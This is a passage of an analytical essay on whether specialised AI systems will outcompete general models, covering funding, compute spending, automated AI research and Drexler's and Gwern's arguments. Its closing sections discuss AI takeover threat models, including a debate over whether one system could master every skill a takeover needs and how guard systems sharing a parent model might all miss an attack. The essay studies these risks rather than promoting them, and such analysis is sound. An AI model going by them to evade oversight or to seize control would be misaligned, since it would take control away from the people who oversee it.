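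General AI developers can offer staff much more money than specialised ones. Anthropic expects to owe about $3.8 billion in tax as its staff's share awards turn into shares. That is around $700,000 per current employee in tax alone, although some of the awards may belong to former employees. The $3.8 billion is also about as much as investors put into legal AI companies worldwide in 2025.

Engineers are moving both to and from developers of general models. In July 2025, Google agreed to pay $2.4 billion to license technology from Windsurf, a start-up that made a coding assistant, and hired its key staff without buying the company. In the other direction, Mira Murati and other former OpenAI researchers founded Thinking Machines, which raised $2 billion in its first round and sells tools for adapting models. LeCun's departure from Meta was a similar move.

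Developers of general models also hire lawyers, doctors and other experts to help train the models. Mercor, a company that finds these experts, reached a valuation of $10 billion in October 2025. A good deal of specialised knowledge is now going into general models, whereas Szabo expected it to go into specialised software.

Pay is probably a better guide than headcount to which employers are winning the competition for engineers, but it isn't independent of investors' opinions, because much of it is in shares. When investors double their valuation of a company, its engineers' pay goes up even if its models haven't changed.

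### Computing power

Figures from Epoch AI that Stanford HAI reproduces show what the two largest general developers spend on computing, mostly on capacity rented from cloud companies:

| | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | $5.8 billion | $16.3 billion |
| Anthropic | $2.5 billion | $6.8 billion |

OpenAI split its 2025 spending almost evenly between inference and R&D, which includes training. The R&D spending clearly went to general AI, but the inference spending is harder to classify because the same chips run both chatbots and other companies' specialised products.

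No comparable figures exist for specialised firms as a group, but their funding gives a rough upper limit on their computing spending. Investors put $15.4 billion into AI companies in pharmaceuticals and biotechnology in 2025. Even if those companies had spent all of it on computing, they would have spent less than OpenAI. This comparison leaves out older companies that pay for computing from their own profits. Meta and Google, for instance, run specialised models on an enormous scale to choose advertisements and videos, and counting those models would make the specialised share considerably larger.

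Spending rose even faster in 2026. Anthropic's computing and infrastructure costs for the first nine months rose by $14.4 billion, or 329%, from a year earlier. This implies a total of nearly $19 billion, more than half its revenue for the period. Anthropic has also committed to about $901 billion of future spending, nearly all of it on computing and infrastructure. It must pay $70.7 billion of this within a year, about 87% of the October run rate. If growth slowed sharply, Anthropic would still have to pay for chips that its customers might not need.

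### Firms that trained their own models

Character.AI, whose users chat with invented characters, built its own large language models until October 2024. Its interim chief executive said that training frontier models had become "difficult to finance on even a very large start-up budget" (Fortune (2024)). The company's main problem was cost, whereas Bloomberg's financial model, described earlier, lost its lead to a better general model. A firm in Character.AI's position can instead adapt models that others have trained.

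Two more recent attempts took that route. Burn-Murdoch and O'Connor (2026) discuss both in *هل تهدد نماذج الذكاء الاصطناعي الأصغر شركات التكنولوجيا الكبرى؟* ("Do smaller AI models threaten the big technology companies?"), a July 2026 Financial Times column that Al Bayan published in Arabic. They begin by warning that when developers of specialised models claimed to have matched the frontier, they had often matched only the previous generation of general models.

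Harvey, a legal AI company, worked with Fireworks AI to adapt Kimi 2.6, an inexpensive Chinese general model. They had it attempt a set of legal tasks, then trained it on only its correct answers. Its performance rose by about 40%, which brought it level with frontier models at an eleventh of the cost. But a few days before Harvey published the results, Anthropic had released a new version of its Opus model, which retook the lead on the same tests, though Harvey's model still cost less.

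Bridgewater, an investment firm, may have found an advantage that lasts longer. It wanted a model to sort through financial documents the way its own investors would. Written instructions from its experts helped, but accuracy stayed below 80%. Burn-Murdoch and O'Connor suggest this is because experts can't put everything they know into words. A model can instead learn from examples of what they do.

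Examples from experts are expensive, so Bridgewater used as few as it could. Its paper *Learning to Replicate Expert Judgment in Financial Tasks* explains that people without investment expertise first labelled the documents. The researchers trained a model on those labels and then had it label the same documents. They sent an expert only the cases where the model's answer differed from the original label, because those cases were either difficult or mislabelled. They then trained Qwen3-235B, an open Chinese general model, on Thinking Machines' Tinker service.

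The result was about 85% accurate, made nearly 30% fewer errors than frontier models and cost a fourteenth as much. These numbers come from the companies' own tests, as The Decoder's *GPT and Claude failed Bridgewater's finance tests* points out, and Thinking Machines sells the service that Bridgewater used. The explanation is still plausible, because no general developer can train on Bridgewater's private judgements unless Bridgewater shares them. This resembles the "transfer gap" that Barnett measured for invented biographies.

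Thinking Machines has chosen to supply customisation and isn't currently trying to beat OpenAI and Anthropic on benchmarks. To support customisation, it trained its own general model, Inkling, which anyone can download and fine-tune. Axios' *Mira Murati's Thinking Machines debuts first AI model* (2026) reports that the last stage of Inkling's training used data from other open models, including Kimi K2.5. A specialised model made from Inkling would therefore depend on at least two general models.

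### Depending on somebody else's model

A firm that builds a product on a rented model avoids the cost of training one but depends on its supplier's prices and decisions. In *The Economics of AI Foundation Models*, Xu, Wang and colleagues (2026) use a mathematical model to study how this dependence develops. In their setup, an established developer supplies a general AI model, an application firm adapts it, and a rival developer later arrives with another.

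While the application firm uses the first model, its staff learn where that model fails and how to correct it, so adapting the next version costs less. Much of this knowledge is of little use with a different model. Suppose adapting the next version would cost $50,000 and adapting the rival's model $200,000. If the two models are otherwise equal, the first supplier can charge up to $150,000 more than its rival before the firm has a reason to switch.

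When this learning is strong, the supplier does best by charging a low fee at first, so that the application firm gains experience with its model and stays. Today's low prices for general models could therefore be partly an investment in keeping customers. The supplier has a much weaker hold if the firm can take that experience to another supplier, which is another reason for a firm to keep its own examples and tests.

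The supplier may also sell products that compete with its customers'. In the third quarter of 2026, more than half of the Anthropic customers who had spent at least $100,000 in a year used one of its applications as well as its developer platform, up from about 30% at the end of 2025.

Open models reduce some of these risks because a firm can keep running a model it has already downloaded, but developers may stop releasing new ones. Meta let anyone download its Llama models through 2025 but didn't do the same with Muse Spark in 2026. Burn-Murdoch and O'Connor add that relying on Chinese models carries a political risk, and so does relying on American ones. The US government briefly restricted exports of two Anthropic models in 2026.

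### What businesses buy and run

Surveys show that general-purpose AI tools have become common in business, but they provide little information about the size of the models. In McKinsey's 2025 survey, reproduced by Stanford HAI, 88% of respondents said their organisation used AI in at least one part of the business, and 79% said it regularly used generative AI. Agents were still rare: in most parts of the business, at least two-thirds of respondents reported no use of them, and in nearly all parts, fewer than 10% had deployed them widely. The survey counts organisations equally regardless of how much they use AI, whether they summarise a few emails or make a billion model calls a month.

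Adapted models are numerous. Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, counted more than 150,000 published derivatives of Alibaba's Qwen models in August 2026. Xu and Wang's team caution that this figure doesn't measure market share. Some of the derivatives may have been used only by their makers, and private ones like Bridgewater's may not be counted at all.

Most claims about what customers prefer come from people with something to sell. The head of SiliconFlow, a Chinese company that hosts open models, said that most of his customers had got better results than proprietary models by fine-tuning an open one on their own data (Fortune, *Outside the U.S. and Europe, the momentum of China's open-source AI models*, 2025). Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told the Financial Times that people often "just want the best model" (Criddle and Murgia). Both may be right about their own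 customers, since companies are more likely to go to SiliconFlow if they want to fine-tune an open model and to OpenAI if they want the best available one.

Anthropic's accounts are more useful because they record what customers spent. About 250 customers had each spent at least $10 million in the previous 12 months, and more than 1,900 had spent at least $1 million. At the prices discussed earlier, a company spending $10 million a year on a few simple, repetitive tasks would save a lot of money by switching to specialised systems. Either those customers use Claude for work that is hard to divide into such tasks, or they haven't yet optimised their spending, and each explanation probably applies to some of them.

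### Earlier forecasts

A reasonable efficiency argument can be a poor guide to where money will go. For example, in *Alchemy doesn't scale* (Air Street Press, apparently mid-2024), the investment firm Air Street Capital argued that a very powerful general model would be too expensive for many business uses, and compared it to a Ferrari in a built-up city. The firm also pointed to limited supplies of chips and electricity, and wrote that venture capital and sovereign wealth wouldn't "subsidize compute indefinitely".

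Investors were still funding general AI companies about two years later. By the end of June 2026, OpenAI had raised $181.9 billion in venture capital and Anthropic $124.3 billion, according to PitchBook (2026). Computing capacity was still limited, but OpenAI signed a single contract in 2025 for 4.5 gigawatts of it. Air Street had described one-gigawatt data centres as a serious challenge, and this part of its forecast may yet prove partly right, because the contract doesn't guarantee that the capacity will be built. The Ferrari comparison still holds for many simple tasks, but it hasn't stopped investors from funding general models so far.

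In December 2025, about a dozen people in the industry told Fortune that the future of AI lay in much smaller operations built around specialised agents. *Insiders say the future of AI will be smaller and cheaper* (Edwards, 2025) quotes people from Cognizant, Arm and IBM, all of which had products or investments that would benefit from such a shift. The article also cites an estimate by the bank HSBC that OpenAI would need another $207 billion of funding even if its revenue passed $200 billion by 2030. OpenAI raised $132 billion of new money in the first nine months of 2026.

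The forecast of small agents had no date, so one year of evidence can't refute it, and use of small models may also have grown quickly. But spending on general models didn't fall. Anthropic's revenue rose by about 1,200% over the year to September 2026.

### Why general models attract so much capital

One explanation is returns to scale, since the developer of a general model can spread costs and improvements across many tasks. Anthropic's existing customers spent about nine times as much in 2026 as they had a year before, as would be expected if each improvement made the model useful for more of their work. But spending on a specialised product could grow in the same way if the product suddenly became much better, so the figure doesn't confirm this explanation.

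Martin Casado, a partner at the investment firm a16z, offers another explanation in *Bitter Economics* (2025). He argues that model training can absorb far more capital than ordinary software development. Adding people to a software project often slows it down, because they have to coordinate with everyone else. He says that investors who give a young software company too much money usually harm it. At an AI developer, a small team can instead use the money to buy data and chips and train a better model.

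The numbers fit this account quite well. Anthropic had raised about $23 million per employee by mid-2026. A software company that wanted to spend $10 billion on engineers at $500,000 a year would need 20,000 person-years, whereas an AI developer can spend the money on chips. Casado's firm invests in AI companies, so it benefits if large funding rounds seem sensible, but he writes that AI is "often a tremendously inefficient way to solve a problem".

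His argument doesn't strictly require general models. A company that trained a model only on weather or proteins could also buy more chips. But it would reach a limit sooner if it ran out of data or the task was already nearly solved. Nobody could usefully spend a billion dollars on the 513-parameter forecaster. So general models attract large investors because they can absorb more capital, which is in some ways the opposite of being efficient.

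Some investors may be paying mainly for the possibility of AGI. An investor who thought a company had a 5% chance of becoming worth $20 trillion could justify valuing it at $1 trillion, even if it would otherwise be worth nothing. Such beliefs probably affect the valuations of some developers, but they aren't needed to explain Anthropic's. Its market value after the first day of trading was about $1.3 trillion, or 16 times its October run rate. That is high, but investors often pay high multiples for companies growing much more slowly.

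Speculation almost certainly plays some part, because Anthropic's valuation has changed more sharply than Claude's efficiency could have. Prospective investors valued the company at up to $2 trillion in early October 2026 and at $1.2 trillion to $1.3 trillion a month later, after a company briefing and a fall in technology shares. On the first day of trading, Anthropic's shares opened 34% above the offer price and closed 17% above it.

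Anthropic's suppliers are also among its investors. AMD, Broadcom, Google and others were expected to put $26 billion into the company before it went public. A chip maker that invests $1 billion in a customer may get much of it back in orders, which it records as revenue. This can be a sensible way to finance a growing business, but it makes demand look stronger than it would if all the money came from outside the industry.

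Sarah Myers West of the AI Now Institute, which studies the social effects of AI, says in the institute's *What if tech execs don't really need all these data centers* that there are many ways to build AI, some of which use much less power. She thinks it is no coincidence that the industry settled on the largest models while companies with cloud businesses dominated it, since they can bear costs that smaller competitors can't. This could explain why the money goes to large models, but it doesn't by itself explain why so many customers pay for them.

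These explanations are compatible, and the available figures don't let us distinguish between them, so funding is weak evidence about efficiency. Investors pay for expected profit, which depends on market power and growth as well as on cost. A cheap specialised system, like the invoice reader in the earlier example, can also handle most of the tasks while accounting for little of the spending.

Funding is much stronger evidence about Szabo's actual prediction that general AI would be unable to compete for resources. If today's frontier models count as general AI, then general AI has competed very successfully for capital and computing power, whatever the reason.

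## Under what conditions could a general system overtake specialised ones?

General models have attracted enormous investment, but chess engines, protein models and small invoice readers still do their own tasks better or more cheaply. A general system could overtake these specialised ones without being the best at any one task. It would do so if users moved their work to it, or if nobody could build or run the specialised systems without it.

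A general system could overtake specialised ones if it learned to design specialists on demand, or if tasks changed faster than anyone could build specialists for them. It could also do so if more of the valuable work required combining several fields in one plan, or if somebody found a better general method of learning. Some of these conditions work against each other.

### Designing specialists on demand

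In *[LINK] Nick Szabo*, the 2012 forum discussion, Wei Dai objected that many useful algorithms don't exist yet. He argued that a general AI could choose or invent algorithms as needed, whereas people who own only a collection of specialised ones have to do this themselves, and may do it much worse.

Szabo, posting as nickLW, replied that skill at choosing algorithms "is itself a specialty". Someone good at choosing methods for circuit design may be bad at choosing them for tax law. He expected such differences to grow with the software economy, so the software that chooses algorithms would also split into many specialised kinds. He thought markets, rather than any thinking being, would select the choosers, as they do now. He also predicted that any future general AI would be worse than existing algorithms at every particular task, including learning and choosing algorithms.

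Choosing well takes knowledge of the field, as Szabo said, but much of the skill seems to be the same across fields. Anyone who compares candidate models has to set aside test data, give each candidate a fair chance and notice when a result looks too good to be true. The automatic search procedure that Xu and Gupta's team used worked in both genomics and satellite imaging. It was narrow in that it adjusted only a few settings of one type of network, but nobody had to rebuild it for each field.

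Markets can choose among specialists only after someone has paid to build them. Suppose five firms each spend $20,000 on a specialist for the same task, and customers settle on the best one. Together the firms have spent $100,000, which is reasonable for a task worth $1 million a year. If the task were worth only $5,000 a year, no firm would enter. A general system that could build and test five candidate specialists for $100 could serve both tasks. Its advantage would be largest on rare tasks, which have the fewest specialists.

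Another participant in *[LINK] Nick Szabo* asked what would happen if engineers came to understand whatever human thinking still contributes to the economy, and reproduced it in software that was as good at engineering itself as its makers had been. The software would then direct part of the economy. If that part grew faster than the part people direct, a general system would have beaten every specialised algorithm available at the time. Szabo would then have to argue that nobody is likely to build such software, rather than that it couldn't compete. If the software's part grew more slowly, there would have to be some reason why computers are worse than brains at this job.

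### The evidence from AI research

Automating AI R&D is the closest thing to a test of Szabo's rejoinder, because AI research consists largely of choosing and designing algorithms. If he was right, narrow systems should be doing this work, but in 2026 the most prominent systems doing it were general models.

In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic reported that Claude "led" 26% of its AI R&D in August, up from under 1% in February. Claude worked under human supervision, and Anthropic noted that its own models made the ratings. In *Research acceleration*, published the same month, OpenAI announced that it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", a system that can, under human direction, do well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. OpenAI also relied on its own measurements. More than half of the successful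 agent tasks that lasted four to eight hours still needed a person to intervene, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026).

Both companies sell the models they were assessing, so the few outside tests are more informative. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) gave agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 the research questions from two unpublished conference papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the papers' original authors rejected both results. These are only two cases, but they suggest that the agents were much better at running experiments than at judging what the experiments had established.

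If automated research were already making a large difference, general progress should have sped up. Epoch AI's Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score, has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024. Between GPT-5 in August 2025 and GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, it rose from 150 to 167, or about 16 points a year. If the pace had doubled and stayed there, it would have risen by about 28 points a year. Epoch did find that progress became about 90% faster after April 2024, but automated research can't explain that, because Claude led almost none of Anthropic's research until 2026.

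Simple arithmetic suggests that it was too early to expect research to double in speed. If the 26% of research that Claude led took no time, and the other 74% took as long as before, research would be about 1.35 times as fast (1/0.74). Doubling the speed this way would require automating half the work completely. The calculation is crude, because Claude also helps with the rest of the research and people and models work in parallel. Benchmarks also lag behind research, so an acceleration that began in mid-2026 might not be visible yet.

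Szabo could still argue that skill at AI research may be one more specialty, which Anthropic and OpenAI have worked especially hard to develop. A model that is good at improving language models isn't necessarily good at designing a wind turbine controller. Most of this research also goes into making the next general model rather than specialists for other people's tasks. So the evidence counts against his expectation that narrow programs would do the choosing, but it doesn't yet show that one system can choose and design well across unrelated fields.

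### General capability without a general agent

Drexler's Comprehensive AI Services, mentioned earlier as a possible answer to Garfinkel, offers a way to get specialists on demand without a single system that does everything. Drexler (2019), in *Reframing Superintelligence*, starts from what AI systems do, which is to provide services such as translation, and from how people produce them. The argument goes roughly like this:

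1. Developing an AI system consists of tasks, such as collecting data, designing a model, training it and testing it.
2. Engineers can automate these tasks one by one, with systems that each do part of the work.
3. This speeds up AI development, including the development of better systems for developing AI. Progress feeds on itself across many systems, and none of them has to rewrite itself.
4. One of the available services is therefore the development of new services. When somebody needs something that no existing system does, this service produces a system that can do it.
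5. The range of services keeps growing until it covers nearly everything people want done.

The botanist's handwriting was too rare a problem to justify the cost of its own model. Under Drexler's scheme, a museum would describe the reader it wanted. One service would interpret the request, another would find out which letters mattered most, and others would design, build and test the reader, then monitor it for errors in use. The finished reader wouldn't have to learn anything further, because Drexler treats the ability to do a task as separate from the ability to learn it. Together, the services would have general intelligence in the sense that they could develop any missing capability.

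Drexler's theory is close to Szabo's world of specialised programs, but adds a mechanism for producing programs that don't yet exist. Drexler says the new services can be "both narrow and broad", so a chat model could be one of them, which makes the theory harder to refute. It is mainly an argument against the idea that advanced AI must be a single agent that improves itself and does everything.

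*How Lumpy AI Services?*, by the economist Robin Hanson, quotes early critics of Drexler's proposal, including the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah. Shah agreed that Drexler's services would probably come before a general agent, because systems assembled from parts tend to be ready sooner and need less computation. But he expected a single agent to do better at most tasks once somebody could build one, because training one network on a whole task had repeatedly worked better in deep learning than designing separate stages. For instance, a speech translator with separate stages might turn speech into text and then translate the text. If the first stage drops a speaker's sarcastic tone, the second can't recover it, whereas a single network can learn to keep whatever the translation needs.

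Richard Ngo, another AI safety researcher, objected that many complex tasks are hard to divide into separate ones. Combining services to do something new might require a broad understanding of the world, which would bring back the general system the scheme was meant to avoid. He also argued that if many services need similar abilities, putting those abilities in one system is probably more efficient. Peter McCluskey, who reviewed the report more favourably, noted that dividing a program into modules usually makes it easier to develop, but that this seems to matter less in machine learning.

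### How lumpy are tasks?

Hanson thought Drexler and his critics disagreed mainly about how "lumpy" tasks are. A lump is a set of tasks that would be done much less efficiently if they were split among separate services. An economy of specialised services can work well if most lumps are small, but if one lump contains most of the useful tasks, a single general system will do them.

In a simple case, one system drafts a contract for $3, another checks it against a company's accounts for $3, and a general system does both for $6.50. If passing the contract between the two specialised systems costs $1, they cost $7 in total, and the tasks form a lump, meaning that it is cheaper for one system to do both. If a better interface cuts that cost to 20 cents, the specialised systems cost $6.20 and become the cheaper option. So whether tasks form a lump depends on how well systems exchange work as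 well as on the tasks themselves, and it can change as interfaces improve.

Economists have studied a similar question about when firms should make something themselves and when they should buy it from others. According to Hanson, they usually find that firms do better to make things that need close coordination with their main decisions or are hard to specify in a contract. Otherwise, smaller firms tend to be more efficient. Marx and Engels expected capitalism to end with a few giant firms running everything, but most scholars now think unregulated firms wouldn't become that large. Hanson suspected AI researchers of making the same mistake about general AI, and of ignoring how often people have underestimated the need for structure in large software systems.

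Comparing general models to large firms is a useful warning, but the comparison has limits. Firms become inefficient partly because managers have limited attention and information gets lost between departments. A model has different problems, such as interference between tasks and a higher cost per call. A firm's size also doesn't determine the breadth of the models it uses, since a company with ten employees can rent a frontier model and a very large company can run thousands of narrow ones.

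Events since 2019 have supported parts of each position. Developers train a model, fix its parameters and sell access to it, so learning and use are separate, much as Drexler described. AI research also seems to be getting automated more in the way he described than by a lone machine rewriting itself. Many copies of a model do research tasks of limited length, and OpenAI says people still set its research priorities.

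Single AI systems have turned out to cover more tasks than Drexler's emphasis on task-focused systems suggested. In 2019, a company that wanted to translate documents, summarise them and write software would have needed separate services. A single chat model now does all three. Ngo's point about shared abilities explains this well, because almost any office task requires a system to read instructions and documents in ordinary language, and a developer has to pay for that ability only once. Drexler has since accepted that language models weaken but don't destroy his argument that a single system with such broad abilities would be too complex.

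Shah was right about the order, since separate translation and speech services came first. His prediction about a single agent has been only partly confirmed. General models displaced specialists in much language work, but agents still call search engines, calculators and other programs. This kind of structure has persisted so far, as Hanson expected.

### Systems that act and choose their own computations

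*Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, an essay by the independent writer Gwern Branwen, makes a different case for integrated systems. A tool AI gives answers and leaves people to act on them, like a map program that suggests a route. An agent acts on its own, like a self-driving car. Gwern argues that agents will outcompete tools because they are worth more to their owners and become more intelligent.

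The economic part relies on Amdahl's law, a rule from computer engineering. If a fraction p of a job becomes s times as fast, the whole job becomes

1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

times as fast. In Gwern's example, a person accounts for half the time that a share-trading program takes to reach a decision. However fast the program becomes, the pair can never work more than twice as fast as they do now. The faster and better the machine gets, the more its owner loses by keeping the person involved. In chess contests between teams of people and programs, the people at first contributed a lot. By about 2007, according to Gwern, victories increasingly came from exploiting the other side's human mistakes.

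Intelligence here refers to a system's control over its own computation. The system can choose which parts of its input to examine closely, how long to work on a problem, which examples to learn from next and even how to design its successor. Suppose a laboratory wants to find the temperature between 0 and 100 degrees at which a glue fails, to within one degree. If it tests temperatures at random, it will probably need a hundred or more tests. If it uses each result to choose the next test, it can start at 50 and halve the remaining range each time, which takes seven tests.

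Gwern also gives a short proof that agents can do at least as well as tools. An agent can always choose just to answer questions, as a tool does, and it can do better wherever acting helps. He notes that this holds only if the agent has enough data to learn when it shouldn't act. But he concedes that agents are harder to build and may need much more computation to train.

A general system that can call every specialist can do whatever they can, but using it to pass on each task adds cost. At the prices given earlier, a typical call to GPT-6 Astra costs about 80 times as much as a call to a small specialist, so nobody would pay Astra to forward invoices one at a time to an invoice reader. But it could make sense to pay Astra once to build the reader and connect it to the company's accounts. The general system would then have outcompeted the engineers who build specialists, but the specialists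 would still do most of the work.

Drexler holds that general agents "offer no compelling value" over a system of services. In his view, AI is valuable for the services it delivers, and a single agent would perform similar functions to a set of services, but organise them differently. He adds that separate services can compete with and check each other. His position is compatible with Gwern's argument, because agents can be among the services.

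An agent can also be very narrow. Gwern's own example of the benefits of acting is AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, which reached a professional standard by learning from human games and then became superhuman by playing against itself. AlphaGo could only play Go, so his argument is strong evidence for letting systems act but weaker evidence about how many tasks each should do.

It supports breadth more directly where he imagines a company that designs networks automatically. Customers would upload their data and say how serious each kind of error is for them. One top-level network would then design a model for each customer, using what it learned from thousands of earlier requests. If lessons from one request help with others, a broad designer should beat Szabo's narrow choosers, even if everything it designs is narrow.

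### When tasks change quickly

A specialist is useful only between the day its developers finish it and the day its task changes. If building one takes b weeks and the task stays the same for L weeks, the specialist is up to date for a fraction 1 − b/L of the time. If building takes six weeks and the task changes once a year, this is 88%. If the task changes every eight weeks, it falls to 25%, and a firm paying $20,000 for each new version would spend $130,000 a year. A general model may need only a new paragraph of instructions each time the task changes.

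This should matter most where people deliberately change the task, as in fraud or computer security. Gwern points out a related weakness in models that learn only from records of expert work. Experts avoid the worst mistakes, so the records contain few examples of what to do after one, and the models can fail badly outside routine situations. Broader training might help, although he recommends letting the system act and learn from the results.

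Many tasks hardly change, however. The rules of chess are fixed, and proteins will go on folding as they do now. When a task's rules do change, a specialised system can sometimes read the new ones from a document, as a general model would. Direct measurements of how long ordinary business tasks stay the same are also hard to find, so nobody knows how much work is stable and how much changes.

Rapid change favours using general models directly only while specialists are slow to build. If a general system could produce a good specialist in an hour, even a task that changed every week would be worth specialising for. The skill-acquisition speed that Goldfeder and colleagues want developers to measure is close to b in this calculation, so progress towards their goal would reduce the advantage that rapid change gives general models.

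### When one plan needs many fields

Some jobs are hard to divide because each decision affects the others. A town planning a hospital has to consider the ground, the budget, ambulance routes, planning law and staffing. Moving the site to save on foundations might add five minutes to an ambulance journey, which could change where the emergency department should go. Five specialists have ten connections between them to manage, and ten specialists have 45. This coordination takes work, and the best plan may still be one that no specialist would propose, because it looks slightly worse within each field and better only when the fields are considered together.

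Drexler wanted people, with a lot of help from AI, to break a goal such as curing cancer into narrower goals that they could check. In a passage quoted in *How Lumpy AI Services?*, McCluskey worried that this might delay a cure by hours or months compared with giving the whole problem to a single agent. He couldn't think of a realistic case in which the delay would give people a strong reason to prefer the agent, but he found the cancer example close enough to be "unsettling".

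Drexler used engineering design as an example of work that consists of distinct subtasks, and argued that the structure of real tasks favours dividing work more finely. People divide work such as designing an airliner partly because no one could learn all the necessary fields in a lifetime. This is much less of a limit for a frontier model, so human practice may not be a good guide to what is efficient for machines.

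The evidence so far suggests that general systems will take over planning before they take over everything else. In the home-automation test described earlier, a commercial general model did the planning and programming while small models did the rest. *An Alternative Trajectory for Generative AI* also puts a general-purpose model in charge, although it argues for specialists. Neither tested a long project that crosses several professions. The rejected research papers are a reason for caution, since the agents could do each piece of engineering but didn't produce a whole that experts would accept.

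### When a better learning method appears

A new method might let a system learn a task from ten examples instead of 10,000, but specialised systems could use it as well as general ones. If each example costs $2 to collect and check, the method would cut the data cost of a new specialist from $20,000 to $20. AlphaZero's learning method worked for several board games, but it produced a separate specialist for each one.

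A better method would favour general systems if it increased transfer between tasks, let a single model keep adding skills without forgetting old ones, or worked only in very large training runs. Pre-training on huge amounts of text had some of these properties. Unlike the slow general learner Szabo had imagined, language models also started out trained on much of what human specialists had written.

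Hanson argues that innovation rarely comes in lumps large enough for one small system to leap ahead of all the others. If he is right, general systems will overtake specialists a few tasks at a time, and rivals will have time to copy the methods that work. The steady rise of Epoch's index is consistent with this, though an average over many benchmarks could hide a sudden change in one field. LeCun's AMI Labs is developing world models, one candidate for a new method, which could help many kinds of robot at once or give each kind a better specialist.

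### What would show that a condition holds

Each of these signs is something that an outside organisation could measure without relying on a developer's own ratings.

| Condition | Observable sign |
|---|---|
| A general system designs specialists on demand | In several unrelated fields, one system builds specialists that match those of expert teams, at lower total cost and without help from engineers |
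| Tasks change faster than specialists can be built | Firms retire specialised models before recovering their cost because the task has changed, and replace them with general models under new instructions |
| The work needs many fields in one plan | On long projects with equal budgets, independent experts prefer the work of one general system to that of specialists under a general coordinator |
| A better general learning method appears | One model learns unrelated new skills from as few examples as a purpose-built learner needs, and keeps its old ones |

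## If specialised systems are more efficient, is general AI less likely or less dangerous?

Szabo believed that the efficiency of specialised systems made general AI harmless as well as unprofitable. In the comments under his essay, he predicted that it would pose no threat that specialised software hadn't already posed on a far larger scale. His reasoning, there and in the 2012 forum discussion, goes roughly like this:

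1. Specialised programs will be doing nearly all intellectual work by the time anyone builds a general AI.
2. The general AI will be worse than those programs at every particular task.
3. A system that is worse at every task can't win in business or in war.
4. The important threats will therefore come from specialised programs.
5. Those threats arrive gradually, so people can observe each one and deal with it.

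Szabo expected specialised software to replace people in nearly all jobs before general AI arrived, except in jobs such as sports and nail care, where customers want a human. If today's frontier models count as general AI, they came first, while people were still doing most intellectual work. They also beat specialists on some of the language tasks described earlier.

### What a second-best system can do

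Even a general system that was worse at everything could matter, because firms and governments build things for reasons other than efficiency. The United States paid for the Moon landings largely for prestige, and a laboratory might build a general AI to learn how intelligence works. Buyers may also accept lower performance for more flexibility. El-Mhamdi and colleagues, who favour specialisation, concede that generality can benefit a system whose goals include autonomy and resilience. A country that feared losing its foreign suppliers might choose a less efficient general system for that reason.

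*AGI soon, but Narrow works Better* predicts that narrow systems will outcompete general ones, and also gives better-than-even odds that researchers will overcome the main obstacles to AGI within five to ten years. These predictions are compatible because efficiency has less influence on whether somebody builds general AI than on how much people will use it.

One commenter told Szabo that a general AI wouldn't have to beat everyone, only earn enough to pay for the resources it used. Szabo answered that even this would be astronomically hard because general learning is so slow. But Anthropic's customers covered nearly all its operating costs in the third quarter of 2026, so the commenter seems to have been right about frontier models.

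Szabo accepted that a general AI might use specialised tools, but only the few it knew how to handle and had permission to control. Owners can limit an AI by refusing permission, but agents are useful largely because their owners let them use email, files and other programs.

A system that is second best at every task can still be the best at carrying out a plan that combines them. Suppose a plan has five steps, and specialists succeed at each step 95% of the time while a general system succeeds 90% of the time. If nothing goes wrong between steps, the specialists complete the plan 77% of the time and the general system 59%. But if each of the four handovers between specialists has an 8% chance of ruining the plan, the specialists' figure falls to 55%. They stay ahead only if at least 93.5% of handovers succeed.

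### Would the best system in every field be a specialist?

Two participants in an online discussion of AI takeover disagreed about whether one system could be good enough at every skill a takeover would require. The first listed eight abilities that developers are likely to train for anyway, including strategic planning, cybersecurity, engineering and running large organisations. The second replied that people train for all of these too, but nobody outperforms 99.9% of workers at every one of them. The second participant expected the top performer in each field to remain a specialist, even though AI systems might share a basic design as people share a biology.

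If the eight abilities were independent, the chance of one person being in the top 0.1% at all of them would be one in 10²⁴. They aren't independent, and the first participant argued that they are especially closely linked in general AI, since GPT-4 was better than GPT-3 at nearly everything. The sceptic said that a 20-year-old is also better than a 10-year-old at most things, but adults still specialise.

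They agreed on more than it had seemed. The sceptic accepted that a single AI might outperform all people at every task, and doubted only that it would also outperform all other AIs. The sceptic thought a takeover depends on how capable a system is compared with its rivals, so specialised rivals would make a takeover extremely unlikely. The sceptic put the annual risk of human extinction over the next ten years at about one in a million.

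That figure seems far too confident, because it holds only if the rivals are willing and able to help. The evidence from programming contests suggests that the best system in many fields will be a specialist derived from a general model, and such specialists may share their parent's faults. Suppose 1,000 systems guard a network and each has a 50% chance of missing a certain attack. If their failures are independent, at least one system will almost certainly notice it. If all 1,000 share a parent model and a blind spot, the chance that they all miss it could be close to 50%.

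Still, competition could limit what any one system can do. The post that prompted the discussion described a scenario in which 1,000 equally powerful safe AIs confront every rogue one. Its author added that rogue systems with different goals would be enemies of each other. A system that expected a stronger rival soon might act before it was ready, and its failure would warn people about the danger. This part of Szabo's picture depends on there being many capable systems that don't all fail in the same way, not on specialists being more efficient.

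### Dangers from specialised systems

Szabo was right that specialised systems can be dangerous, and *AGI soon, but Narrow works Better* also says that narrow AI carries "immense risks". The systems that choose what people see on social media are one example. Under El-Mhamdi and colleagues' definition, a system that only recommends content is specialised even if it has trillions of parameters, because outside users can ask it for only one service.

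These feeds worry Anthony Aguirre, a physicist and co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on risks from AI. In *Keep the Future Human*, an essay revised in March 2025, Aguirre (2023) argues that people should build AI tools instead of AGI. But in its ninth chapter, *Engineering the future*, he warns that companies already use AI heavily in "addictive feed algorithms". He expects them to move on to content that AI generates for one person and adjusts as that person reacts.

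Feeds cast doubt on Szabo's claim that people can deal with specialised threats as they arise. Posting as nickLW, he wrote that the robot apocalypse was arriving "one algorithm at a time" and that people could learn from watching it. Feeds did arrive gradually and in public view, but Aguirre thinks society has failed to control them. People can see a problem and still fail to fix it when the companies responsible profit from it.

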